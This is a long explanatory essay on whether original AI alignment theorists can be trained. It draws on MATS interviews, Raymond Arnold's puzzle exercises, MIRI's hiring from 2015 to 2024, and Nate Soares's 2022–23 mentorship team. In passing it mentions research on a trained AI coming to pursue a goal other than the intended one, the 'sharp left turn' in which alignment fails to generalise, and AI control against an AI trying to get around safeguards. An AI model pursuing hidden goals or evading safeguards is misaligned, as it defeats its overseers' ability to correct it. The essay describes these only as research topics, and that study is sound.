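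According to the interviewees, Connectors need more than study and experimental experience for their conceptual skills to mature. They tend to read extensively and regularly debate with a network of people. yams and colleagues think Connectors need this because they anchor more than Iterators do, holding on to an early view too firmly. Many also have models of advanced AI that no experiment can yet correct. Other people's objections can partly substitute for failed experiments, and can turn a vague intuition into a research agenda. Someone who works alone may also become attached to a theory, never make it intelligible to the rest of the field, and be rejected repeatedly, which slows both their development and their contribution.

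The MATS staff write that people get better at reasoning about AI safety by practicing it, preferably in conversation with a varied group of professionals. A program could arrange those conversations. Newcomers can read the professionals' papers on their own, but they will find it much harder to get ten of them to argue with a half-formed idea, because the professionals are busy and many work in places that are hard for outsiders to enter. The staff concluded that, for Connectors, MATS should be more like a residency than a bootcamp. It should give them regular contact with good researchers, let them direct their own development, and avoid judging them by their short-term output.

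MATS's experience with formal teaching supports the same conclusion. Fellows in its third cohort, who had to attend seminars, rated them lower than fellows in the next two cohorts, who could choose whether to attend. Fellows also rated required readings and discussion groups lower than optional readings. But these ratings don't measure how much fellows learned, and people can learn a lot from classes they dislike.

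The evidence about debate is testimony from anonymous interviews, published as a distilled consensus, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 31 people held a given view or how many Connectors they had watched develop. People with good ideas may also find it easier to get good critics, which would make debate partly a result of ability. Benson-Tilsen's warning about deference also applies, since a newcomer who spends months talking to professionals may absorb their assumptions along with their objections. The variety of the group offers some protection, because a newcomer who hears Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree cannot defer to both.

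### Practising where the answers are known

Raymond Arnold, a developer of the discussion forum LessWrong, worries that newcomers avoid theory because it gives them little feedback. They drift into testing models or studying their internals, where they can see results. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, he proposes training "research taste in novel domains" by starting with problems with known answers.

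Arnold's method has five parts. A learner does difficult exercises with clear answers and reflects after each one on how they could have thought better. The learner also looks for exercises closer to the real goal, and for better ways to notice mistakes in everyday work. Finally, the learner tries things that seem helpful, even if they can't say why. Arnold considers the habit of building good feedback loops more important than the answers to the exercises.

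One of the exercises uses *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose levels keep introducing unfamiliar rules. It takes two to three hours, and Arnold gives the instructions in *Exercise*. The participant opens a level they have never played and, without touching the controls, studies the screen, notes every detail that seems relevant, and guesses how each new element will behave. They then write a complete plan for solving the level, with one or two backups for the steps that might go differently. Anyone who gets stuck sets a timer for ten minutes and tries to list at least ten strategies, which can be as simple as breaking the puzzle into parts or having a snack.

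Next, the participant writes down how likely each step is to work and asks what might happen instead. If a possible surprise seems more likely than the plan, they change the plan. They put a probability on the whole plan before playing. If it fails, they plan again. After three earnest attempts, they can experiment freely. They finish by reflecting for ten minutes on how they could have reached the key idea sooner and where else it might apply. Benson-Tilsen recommends much the same question to people working on alignment.

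Arnold reports in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* that three junior alignment researchers each looked at a level and decided it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They gave that assumption about a 70 percent chance, and it was false. Each of them did this three times, and all nine predictions were wrong. If the probabilities had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of this would have been below one in 30,000. The researchers behaved much like Wentworth's imaginary Carol, who turns away from the hard problem and finds a justification afterwards, except that they learned from the game within minutes that they were wrong.

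A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One person's plan worked the first time. Another's failed, but they had given it a suitably low probability of success. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50 percent chance and was shaken by how unexpected the errors were. These were different people from the first three, so their results are not evidence that the exercise improves anyone. Arnold said he could not yet point to a clearly helpful outcome.

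He also practised on himself with *Thinking Physics*, a book of multiple-choice puzzles that need little mathematics. In the physics version of the instructions, also called *Exercise*, he describes two weeks of practice aimed at being right 95 percent of the time. He got one of the five questions in his final test wrong, and thought he had become significantly better. Five questions are too few to tell, because a person who was right 95 percent of the time would still miss at least one on nearly a quarter of such tests. Arnold also gives no starting score for comparison.

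*Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* lists the most useful things he learned from a year of such practice, including working backwards from the goal, keeping at least three hypotheses, and telling confusion from deconfusion. Early on, he checked an answer when he could think of nothing else to try, and he was usually wrong. Later he learned to wait until any other answer would really surprise him. This skill is plausibly useful to a theorist, because someone with no experiments to rely on has to notice for themselves when an explanation is still vague.

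Such habits may not carry over to other kinds of problems. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a literature review that Arnold commissioned, concludes that people seldom get much better at problems substantially different from the ones they practised. A year-long course in decision-making for 895 Venezuelan school students raised scores on three general ability tests by 0.11 to 0.43 standard deviations. Training that encourages people to make errors looks more promising. In a combined analysis of 2,183 people learning software or programming, it beat training that discourages errors by 0.44 standard deviations, and by 0.8 when learners had to adapt what they had learned to a new situation. It worked better only when learners could clearly see that they had made an error, which they can do with physics puzzles but mostly can't in alignment theory.

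Arnold suggested a proper test of the training, in which a large group would spend a few months on hard problems from several very different fields, each person taking the problems in a random order. If the training worked, people who reached a given problem late in the program would do better on it than people who reached it early. A control group would do only some of the program. He has since called this an expensive goal and given more weight to whether the exercises help people in their own jobs.

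A commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* thought the approach was wrong for early science. Feedback helps people see whether they are getting closer to a target, but in early science nobody knows what the target is. Charles Darwin boarded the *Beagle* believing that species were permanent, and no quick check on his ideas could have led him to consider that they change. The commenter feared that people trained on clear questions would rush to formalise a vague one and lose what was interesting about it. Another participant suspected that such practice transfers mainly to other trivial problems, but admitted that Michael Faraday was a counterexample, since he worked with excellent feedback and was very good at choosing the next question.

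Arnold replied that he was talking about how to train people, and that actual research need not look like the exercises. He agreed that physics puzzles were inadequate and said he would consider the project to be failing if he had nothing much better after six months. But he thought the alternative was to let many people follow their curiosity for years and hope that a few turned out to have good taste. His complaint about the alternative is fair, but it doesn't show that the exercises work.

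A middle course is to practise on alignment itself. Critics and defenders of programs agree on at least one exercise of this kind, Builder/Breaker, a game of proposing and attacking alignment plans. Benson-Tilsen recommends it, and in 2023 MATS included it in what it called the originality part of its training.

### Time without papers

Reading widely, finding critics and practising all take time, during which a theorist may have nothing to show. yams and colleagues say that Connectors often take a long time to develop because they have to absorb many ways of thinking about the problem. Inexperienced ones tend not to contribute much, while experienced ones can change the direction of the field. Developing many of them is therefore very costly and produces few results along the way.

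One of Wentworth's critics thought theorists must stay confused for years. The commenter who brought up Darwin described the pressure on anyone who does. Such people struggle to explain their confusion to others, because a question they could explain would already be half solved. Colleagues tend to think the project is pointless or doomed, so money is hard to get. The commenter thought intense curiosity about the subject usually keeps these people going.

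A program can relieve some of this pressure by paying people a salary, surrounding them with colleagues who understand why the question is hard, and letting them go months without a paper. Benson-Tilsen is more doubtful about mentorship but proposes much the same thing, with newcomers paid to investigate the problem afresh for one to four years. Short fellowships can fund only the beginning of this period. Participants then have to find other support, and the funders of independent research whom MATS interviewed preferred proposals within existing directions.

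The evidence that freedom produces original work is mostly success stories, which have the same bias as the stories about Einstein's persistence. Theorists who don't have to publish also lose one of the few occasions when outsiders examine their work, which makes the regular debate more important. A program that gave theorists time but no critics would lose one of the best arguments for having a program.

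### What the defenders concede

MATS's staff make modest claims for their program. yams and colleagues write that there is no formula for producing or identifying Connectors, although an industry tries to sell one. Developing the skills to contribute to AI safety usually takes years, and the research phase of MATS lasted ten weeks. They say the program therefore relies heavily on identifying talent, because admitting applicants who are 90 percent of the way there is more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch. They also decided to favour Iterators, who are easier to identify and train and who often fit Connector-like roles once they have enough experience.

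Connectors are very hard to identify in advance. A few interviewees thought that intelligence measures or a timed programming test could identify them, but the most widely accepted method was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks, which is much of what a residency consists of. So a program could increase the number of working theorists without teaching them anything, by giving people who already had the ability a chance to show it. This selection effect would be useful to the field, but it would not show that anyone can teach the ability.

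With these concessions, the defenders' claim is much weaker than the one the sceptics attack. Yudkowsky says he knows no way to train the ability, and MATS has no formula either. Wentworth says nothing replaces years of technical study, and MATS looks for people who have already done most of their preparation. The defenders still hold that suitable people will get further with good mentors, critics and time than on their own. Waldinger's findings on mathematicians make this believable for academic success in general. The defenders have much less evidence for original theory, mainly interviews and a handful of small exercises.

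### The points in dispute

The two sides still disagree on five questions. The first is whether anyone can identify suitable people. MATS would rely on weeks of conversation with experts, while Yudkowsky doubts that funders could tell good work from bad without him. The second is whether a learner can pick up an expert's skill at choosing problems, or might acquire only the expert's results and opinions. The third is whether a program can produce originality by aiming for it, as Refine, PIBBSS and AFFINE, three programs for developing new research directions, have tried to do. The fourth is whether the field is short of able people or of jobs for them, which is unclear because few of the organisations MATS spoke to wanted more Connectors. The last is who deserves credit for the existing theorists, since defenders can point to the teachers and colleagues who helped them, and sceptics to what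 they could do before they had any help.

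## What MIRI's recruitment and hiring show

Between 2015 and 2019, MIRI ran workshops, summer programs and internships to find people who could do its kind of research, and by the end it was spending several million dollars a year. This is only a limited test of whether an organisation that wants original theorists can find them, because MIRI was short of money in the years when it mainly wanted theorists, and once it had more, it mainly recruited programmers.

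### The summer program

MIRI began 2015 with three researchers: Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), fewer than five people anywhere had been working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. To "loosen our talent bottleneck", MIRI set up six research workshops and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which first ran for three weeks that July. MIRI ran the program with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Participants paid nothing. The organisers planned it at short notice and would have cancelled it if they had found fewer than 14 good participants.

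According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), participants in the second program spent four days on CFAR's techniques and two on a course in MIRI's research agenda, then three days working together on research topics. In the last three days they practised forecasting, discussed security mindset and talked individually with MIRI's researchers. They ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors and startup founders. MIRI said the program's main purpose was to develop problem-solving skills and mathematical intuition, although it had also proved useful for finding staff.

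| Year | Length | Participants | Applications | Published hires from that year's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | three weeks | no figure | no figure | one full-time, two part-time |
| 2016 | 16 days | 14 | no figure | no figure |
| 2017 | no figure | 20 places | 50 | no figure |
| 2018 | 18 days | 30 places | over 170 | no figure |
| 2019 | 16 days | no figure | no figure | no figure |

People disagreed about what the first program had done for its participants. One participant doubted that anybody had gained new skills, and thought that ideas, changed opinions and new acquaintances were enough to explain the hires. A supporter who had called the program a resounding success conceded that the typical participant had not become more skilled. He meant that it had greatly affected a few people, and that MIRI would have missed at least one hire without it. A mathematician who knew the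 participants said he would have voted to hire several more if MIRI had had the money and staff to take them on.

These hires are evidence against the most extreme sceptical view, that no program can add to the number of people working on alignment theory. They don't show that anybody knows how to train the ability Yudkowsky described. The people MIRI hired may have had it before their training, and a job at MIRI doesn't make someone an original theorist.

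The later programs were more demanding. MIRI (2018) described that year's program as more mathematical than the previous one and better at starting collaborations. The program ended with a burst of new write-ups. The last program on record, in August 2019, included a day when participants published their thoughts on AI safety. The posts MIRI highlighted included two by Wentworth, who is now one of the main doubters.

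### How MIRI found its theorists

The clearest success of the 2015 events was Scott Garrabrant, who later wrote *Embedded Agency* with Abram Demski. Bourgon (2016) reports in *2015 in Review* that the workshops and the summer program led directly to job offers to Garrabrant and another attendee, Mihály Bárász. At the first workshop, Garrabrant had proposed a conjecture connecting the length of proofs with counterfactuals, which are statements such as "if I took the ten" in the example of the two bills. Sam Eisenstat later showed that both the conjecture and a revised version were false, and MIRI hired Eisenstat too, in 2017. Since Garrabrant was already making conjectures about an unsolved problem at the first workshop, he probably did not learn how to do it there, but the event gave MIRI a chance to notice him.

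MIRI had worked with some of its other theorists for about two years before it hired them. After its 2015 fundraiser it began paying research associates, who were based at other institutions but spent much of their time on its problems. Demski and Benson-Tilsen were both associates that year, and MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) lists both among its new staff. Two years of joint work is a more demanding test than MIRI's summer programs or the weeks of conversation that MATS's interviewees favoured.

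MIRI also tried to reach more people. In 2015 it sponsored 36 MIRIx events, where local groups studied and worked on its research problems. In 2016 it held a 22-day colloquium with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and more than 50 people from 25 institutions attended. MIRI has not published attendance figures for the MIRIx events or said how many people it hired through them or the colloquium.

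Internships let MIRI watch people work for longer than a workshop did. According to its *2018 in Review* (2019), MIRI had nine research interns in 2018, who stayed for about two and a half months on average and cost roughly $170,000. It was interested in hiring three of them and had made formal offers to two. The six who came that summer attended the summer program and did their own research, much of it on how an agent could trust a successor that reasons as well as it does.

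One MIRI intern, Evan Hubinger, wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators. The paper is about the danger that training an AI to achieve one goal will produce a system that pursues another. Other researchers soon took up its ideas, so it meets the standard for origination. Hubinger might well have done similar work elsewhere, but the internship put him in the same place as Garrabrant while both were thinking about the problem.

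Hiring more theorists did not bring MIRI more visible progress, at least not quickly. MIRI rated its public research in each area from 1, for limited progress, to 5, for sizable progress. Its work on how agents can model a world that contains them scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016, then 2 in 2017 and 1 in 2018, although Eisenstat, Demski and Benson-Tilsen had joined the staff in 2017. MIRI warned that these scores did not represent its overall progress, because by then it kept much of its research secret. Theoretical discoveries also come irregularly, so even an excellent group might well have two poor years.

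### Recruiting programmers

In 2017 MIRI started a different kind of research, based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. The aim was to build AI on new foundations that would make it easier to understand and align than systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network little by little to reduce its errors. This meant writing a lot of software.

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares explained how this changed whom MIRI could hire. Previously, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and it had required new staff to match its research taste extremely closely. The new work gave researchers clearer signs of what to do next, so MIRI could relax that requirement. It now wanted people who naturally thought in mathematics or code and were about as capable as a very good programmer at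 Google. They didn't need a doctorate, a machine-learning background, research experience or a "1-in-a-million test score".

The same document gives a reason not to hire many theorists. Soares thought that deconfusion had often come from small communities, and that it would have to happen partly in sequence, because some confusions cannot clear up until others have. If he was right, doubling the number of theorists would not double the speed of the work. So MIRI may have hired few theorists partly because it thought it could use only a few.

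MIRI and CFAR created the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops for programmers. The workshops were free, lasted four and a half days, and mixed discussion of AI risk with reasoning techniques. MIRI invited only people its recruiter thought were probably good enough to hire. It ran eight workshops in 2018 and gained one full-time employee and four interns from that year's participants. About ten others had good prospects of joining within a year, and several had gone to other safety organisations. MIRI did not publish the number of participants, so these figures do not show what share of them it hired.

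MIRI also tried training people on the job. In 2017 it gave several software engineers a summer to train as research engineers, and hired one. The next year it spent $54,000 on grants to two people who wanted a few months to retrain for alignment. One of them became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, another nonprofit.

At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to add about ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, including one on a six-month trial, and expected a ninth in February, for a total of 20. This is a respectable result, but for the job that MIRI had described as much easier to fill. Even for that job, its recruiter had expected to hire about ten engineers in one year and hired around five. He said he had learned to be pickier about technical ability, because small differences in competence made large differences to output, and about whether people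 would do well with little direction. He also thought that with more managers MIRI could have hired some excellent engineers who did not suit the way it worked.

Most of these recruits joined a line of research that three established people had already begun. MIRI was hiring for contribution, so how easily it found programmers is weak evidence about whether it could have found people capable of origination.

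### How the hiring ended

Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the new research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. They gave up partly because progress seemed too slow, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, and Soares did not give a shortage of money or applicants as a cause. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments.

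Agent foundations continued alongside it and supplied the two pieces of public work that MIRI found most interesting that year. One was Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, which describes agents without assuming in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins. The other was infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate since at least 2015, and Alex Appel, a summer intern in 2018, developed it. MIRI kept most of its other work private, so these two examples are a poor guide to which of its researchers were the most original. Still, both came from people MIRI had found through workshops, associate positions and internships aimed at mathematicians.

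MIRI did not look for more such people in the following years. It kept the agent foundations team the same size, although Soares mentored a small separate team for a year from 2022. The lack of new theorists on the staff in this period therefore does not show that there were none to find.

By then MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope that any technical research would succeed in time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. MIRI's top priority was now to persuade the public and policymakers. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, which Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored, would leave at the end of the month and its members would continue as independent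 researchers.

### Why MIRI hired so few theorists

One explanation is that very few people have the ability. Applications to MIRI's summer program more than tripled between 2017 and 2018, so it did not lack outside interest. In 2018 it also offered to fund, or help find funding for, "any deep, good, and truly new ideas in alignment", even ones unrelated to its own agenda. Its review of that year mentions only the two retraining grants to individuals. If good new ideas had been common among people who followed MIRI's work, one might expect the offer to have produced more.

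MIRI was rarely well funded and looking for theorists at the same time, which weakens this explanation. In July 2015 it could afford to hire one more researcher, or possibly two, while keeping a year's expenses in reserve. Its income reached $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's, but it began looking for programmers that year. After 2020 it stopped trying to expand the agent foundations team. The summer programs and internships of 2017 to 2019 come closest to a well-funded search for theorists, but MIRI never published how many people it hired from them for agent foundations.

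MIRI's standards and working conditions may also have excluded good people. It is strange to require an extremely close match in research taste from someone who is supposed to start a new direction, because that person is likely to think different questions are important. MIRI could answer that most directions are worthless and that experts use taste to recognise the exceptions. But an organisation that selects for agreement with its own judgment cannot tell from its rejections whether the applicants lacked talent or merely disagreed.

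Secrecy made the search harder still. From 2017 MIRI increasingly withheld its results, partly because it feared they might help people build more capable AI, and partly because its researchers found they thought more freely in private. Soares acknowledged that this would make new researchers harder to attract and evaluate, since MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. Such collaborations had let MIRI assess Demski and Benson-Tilsen at length before hiring them. The policy did less damage in agent foundations, where MIRI kept publishing some of its work.

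MIRI also required people to live in Berkeley to work on its favourite projects. By the end of 2020 it was thinking of leaving Berkeley, after many of its researchers moved to quieter places during the pandemic and found they worked better there. Kosoy's work suggests the requirement was unnecessary for at least some theorists, since associates worked from other institutions.

MIRI's outlook put people off too. Soares wrote that many who came across MIRI's ideas found them pointlessly strange and never changed their minds, while others were persuaded only after months or years. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, extensively reviewed five of MIRI's best recent results and found the work especially difficult to evaluate. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research. An able mathematician choosing a career would have had the same difficulty and less time to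 spend on it. So MIRI probably chose from people already sympathetic to its views, and there is no way to know how many capable theorists were outside that group.

Low pay probably explains less, at least after 2017. MIRI had paid some staff well below market rates, but it raised their salaries in 2018 and told applicants it could probably pay what they needed. Higher wages helped it attract interns, especially engineers who had other offers. MIRI didn't publish how many people turned it down or why, so the effect of pay on theorists is unknown.

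Career prospects were a more serious problem, because specialists in agent foundations had few other places to work if MIRI lost interest. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Deciding to close the team and looking for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked how Demski and Garrabrant were going to eat, and why an organisation campaigning for more time would not support the research that the time was for. If Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency*, could not count on a salary, a talented student had good reason to choose another subject.

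MIRI has since gone back to recruiting through a fellowship, but for different work. In December 2025 it invited applications for an eight-week program whose main goals included finding full-time hires for its Technical Governance Team.

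## A year of direct mentorship at MIRI, 2022–2023

MIRI's hiring is poor evidence about whether its theorists could teach what they knew. The small team that Soares mentored from September 2022 is better evidence, because its members joined largely to learn how he thinks. Four of the six later described the year in a written conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Raemon is Raymond Arnold, who designed the puzzle exercises for training researchers.

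### How the team worked

The idea came from one of the members, Vivek Hebbar. As Soares remembers it, Hebbar asked him to mentor Hebbar and some friends, and Soares was happy to fund them but reluctant to give them much of his attention. They settled on occasional attention, and Soares called the result a "sad/grudging shot". He was still MIRI's executive director when the project began. He saw himself as working with Hebbar, who had a budget to hire the others.

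Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa started first. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen came from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, but nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many had only been through MATS. Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six. Someone in a later discussion put the total at over 200 hours. A doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week gets about 50 hours a year, so the team had much more time with its mentor, but with gaps of about five weeks.

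They began with what Soares calls the sharp left turn, the possibility that an AI's abilities will start to work in many new situations while whatever kept it aligned does not. Kwa described it as an observation that this can happen under some conditions, such as when only a shallow overseer enforces the alignment, plus a claim that practical AGI designs will very likely meet those conditions. According to Barnett, the team hoped at first to write original theory comparable to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger worked on as a MIRI intern.

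The aim changed over time. The team first asked how existing alignment plans would fail, then tried to understand why Soares expected them to fail. Soares thought people had to understand how goal-directed thought works to see the failures, and by the end the team was studying idealised versions of such thought. Barnett said Soares later seemed to believe that this had been the goal from the beginning, but Barnett did not remember that. Barnett thought the team would have chosen better problems if it had known the goal.

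### Two intuitions in tension

Kwa described a large part of Soares's deconfusion method as a two-step process. The researcher first finds two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible. They then explore concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict goes away.

Kwa had heard of a similar process at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where researchers wanted to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Theorems suggested that this was impossible, but in practice people can often get a good idea of what someone wants by watching them. The group moved on fairly quickly to ordinary theory and experiments. Soares's team never reached that stage, and Kwa guessed that its problem was harder.

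An example from Gillen shows how the second step works. One can state his problem as two conflicting intuitions. One is that a learning agent must be free to replace its picture of the world with a better one, but its goal is stated in terms of the old picture, so the goal seems bound to lose its meaning. The other is that people learn physics and still want warm rooms. The problem is especially clear for an agent like AIXI, because each of its hypotheses is a separate program, and something that appears in one may have no counterpart in another.

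Gillen therefore started with an agent whose model of the world was a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends directly only on the variables that point to it. Different models can share variables, so the agent can rewrite one part in more detail and leave the rest alone. Suppose it wants a room to be warm, and at first knows only that the heater H affects the temperature T. It then learns that the heater works by warming the water W in a radiator. It can replace the old link with

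P(T | H) = Σ P(T | W) × P(W | H), summing over the possible values of W

and its goal, which mentions only T, still means what it did before. Gillen said the approach works only sometimes. If the agent adopted a theory with no variable for temperature at all, for instance, the original problem would return.

Barnett then pointed out that this agent did not seem able to plan to gather evidence. Reading a thermometer is useful only if the agent might act differently afterwards, so a plan to read it has to include a prediction of how the agent will plan later. The team worked through examples and changed the model, but each change exposed another fault, and they soon needed an agent that could model its own future planning.

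In this way, Gillen unintentionally arrived at the reasons for two older lines of MIRI research. One was Vingean reflection, which asks how an agent can trust a later version of itself that may be smarter. The other was logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He said the exercise produced no insight that was new to other people, but it taught him a lot and gave him more respect for that work. He found it hardest to make a model that captured the problem but was small enough to work through on paper, because difficulties tended to look easy to patch until he had such a model.

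### Why Kwa learned only the second step

Kwa felt much more competent at the second step by the end of the project. He considered it basically normal research, though harder than usual because there are few examples of the systems in question, and he thought standard problem-solving advice applied. But he never learned the first step and did not know how Soares did it. Intuitions are useful for this purpose only if someone can analyse them rigorously, and Kwa found his teammates' intuitions either dumb or inscrutable.

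In one of the team's exercises, on free will, a driver passes a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve. The driver feels that they could have swerved, but in a deterministic universe they could not have. To Kwa this looked like a confusion about the word "could", and he felt no exciting conflict. He later explained that resolving the conflict by giving "could" two definitions, and declaring each side right under its own, removes any chance of a discovery. Someone who holds both intuitions for longer might get as far as functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were deciding what its own algorithm outputs. Kwa said the hardest part was having the intuitions to begin with.

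He did have them about rockets. Hydrogen and oxygen release the most energy per kilogram when they burn with nothing left over, yet engines run with extra hydrogen, which lowers the energy but makes the exhaust faster. A reader did the calculations and attributed most of the effect to temperature, since the ideal mixture burns so hot that some of the water it produces breaks apart again and wastes energy. This conflict is easy to notice because engineers' measurements of the exhaust contradict a simple calculation. Agent foundations usually has no such measurements, so the researcher has to decide which vague feeling deserves months of work.

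Hebbar suggested that this is hard to teach because a problem that nobody has stated formally depends on a particular intuition. One person may therefore understand the problem well enough to work on it but be unable to pass that understanding on. Yudkowsky had the same difficulty with his apprentice Marcello.

However, Kwa's experience is not conclusive. He cut back to quarter time on the project around March 2023, and the most useful teaching seems to have come after that. He thought Hebbar and Gillen might be better at the first step because they had met with Soares more often.

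### Four accounts of the same year

Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the team's output. For most of the year, he said, the members would examine a problem, realise that it was intractable or not what they wanted, and abandon it after a few days or a few months. They learned very little from these failures. He thought people practising a skill should probably succeed at least half the time, and the team did not. He blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's eccentric methods and the difficulty of communicating with Soares. Still, he had learned to think more concretely about cognition, the main skill Soares was trying to teach. He also thought that, without Soares, nothing would have distinguished the team from other junior researchers.

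Gillen had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life. He agreed that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and estimated that poor communication had made it take about twice as long. But Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems seemed odd to him, since much of the skill they were trying to learn was how to turn a vague confusion into a concrete problem. He thought they had managed this quite a few times. He especially valued the last few months, when Soares looked at their research, told them when it was going wrong, and gave them ways to recognise similar mistakes.

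Hebbar wrote briefly that he was still working on a direction he had started around the end of June and was somewhat excited about, and that it definitely would not have happened without Soares's mentoring. Unlike Kwa, he did not find the problems too vague. His own was far from formally defined but concrete enough to work on, and he thought he was naturally more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended questions.

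Barnett placed himself between Kwa and Gillen. He was disappointed by the lack of progress but thought he had become much better at thinking about alignment and could now predict how Soares would say a proposal fails. Around June 2023 the team came to understand what Soares wanted and began to learn specific research methods, but Barnett called this "too little, too late". In comments collected in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, he said he would probably still choose to join.

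Two of the six team members, Lucassen and Larsen, did not take part in the conversation, so their verdicts are missing. The other four disagree less than they appear to. All four learned something, and none claimed that the team had solved an important problem. They differ mainly in how well they tolerated vagueness and how much of the later teaching they received.

### Long gaps and secrets

Kwa thought a short meeting every week would have been better than a week of long ones every month and a half, but Soares had said that weekly meetings would be more of a burden for him. The long gaps let at least one misunderstanding go uncorrected. Kwa asked for projects that were outside the main direction but that Soares would approve of, and they came up with two. One was to build a system with understandable workings that could solve Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader has to work out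 what a pronoun refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks copy an artistic style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been very excited about them.

Soares remembers this differently. After only skimming the conversation, he wrote in a reply at the end that Kwa kept asking how to learn abstract skills by studying a small language model. Soares saw no way to do that, but told Kwa to go ahead if he felt he had something to learn from it. He was trying to teach Kwa to follow his own curiosity and learn from the results. Soares said he would have been doing such experiments himself if he had seen a way to solve alignment with them, and that the hopes behind the project had not been his.

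Barnett thought the team had often lost several months to work that Soares did not consider promising. He guessed that Soares withheld his preferred direction either to test the members' research taste or because he thought telling people what to do goes badly. Benson-Tilsen similarly recommends that mentors give guidance at the most abstract level possible. But Soares might not find out for weeks that the team had misunderstood abstract advice, while a climbing coach can see at once when a climber has.

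The conversations were also difficult. Kwa said Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, which taught the team to disagree with him less. Kwa thought Soares could probably persuade him on about a third of their disagreements, but he was afraid to raise them all, which made it harder for Soares to correct his mistakes. In the separate discussion, Soares wrote that an onlooker would have found him sad and pained, inclined to talk in "annoying parables", and apparently not very hopeful that any of it would work. MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, later said that Soares no longer managed any staff directly, and that anyone who wanted to work under him would first hear about other people's experiences and could begin with a trial period.

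Soares did not share most of his specific models of how intelligence works with the team, because he thought they were close to ideas that could make AI more capable. He saw some benefit in sharing them, but reasoned that good researchers could manage without them and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. Kwa thought the project would have been more likely to succeed if Soares had shared everything. Gillen, who joined later, found the secrecy rules basically reasonable.

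The rules also cut the team off from critics. Members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas with outsiders, though they could share their own. Since they had joined to absorb his way of thinking, they could hardly tell his ideas from their own, and Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares later said he had left such decisions to Hebbar's judgment but had perhaps not made this clear to the others.

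A team member later roughly estimated the danger in a comment. They gave a 15 percent chance that Soares's way of thinking would be useful for building more capable AI. If it was useful, they put the chance that it would spread at 15 percent if the team was careful and 50 percent if the members talked to many people. These estimates imply a risk of about 2 percent with care and 7.5 percent without, so openness added about five percentage points. Earlier in the project, the same person would have put the chance of usefulness at 45 percent, which would triple both risks.

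The harm from not talking to outsiders is easier to see. Late in the project, an outside researcher pointed out enough problems to the team that Kwa would have left sooner had he heard them sooner. For most of a year, Soares's team had almost none of the regular argument with experts that MATS's interviewees recommended.

### Where the members went

Kwa left wanting to work on problems with better feedback, and had come to doubt that early deconfusion deserves much investment. He pointed out that John von Neumann had reasoned his way to some of the principles of heredity, but that biologists learned far more once they had X-ray data on DNA. A commenter replied that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had predicted important features of the molecule from first principles in 1944, and that his ideas guided the people who discovered its structure. Kwa recommended the reply to his readers and changed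 his mind about a similar example from relativity. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa*, he studied the internal workings of AI models (interpretability) through MATS, then joined METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do.

Barnett is still at MIRI, but on its Technical Governance Team, where he studies how regulators could use tests of AI systems. At the end of the project, he had wondered whether technical alignment was too hard and whether he should work on communication and politics instead.

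Hebbar and Lucassen are both on the technical staff of Redwood Research, and MATS's *Redwood Research* lists both as mentors. Most of Hebbar's posts since 2025, as listed in *Vivek Hebbar*, are about training and AI control, which means designing safeguards that should work even if an AI is trying to get around them.

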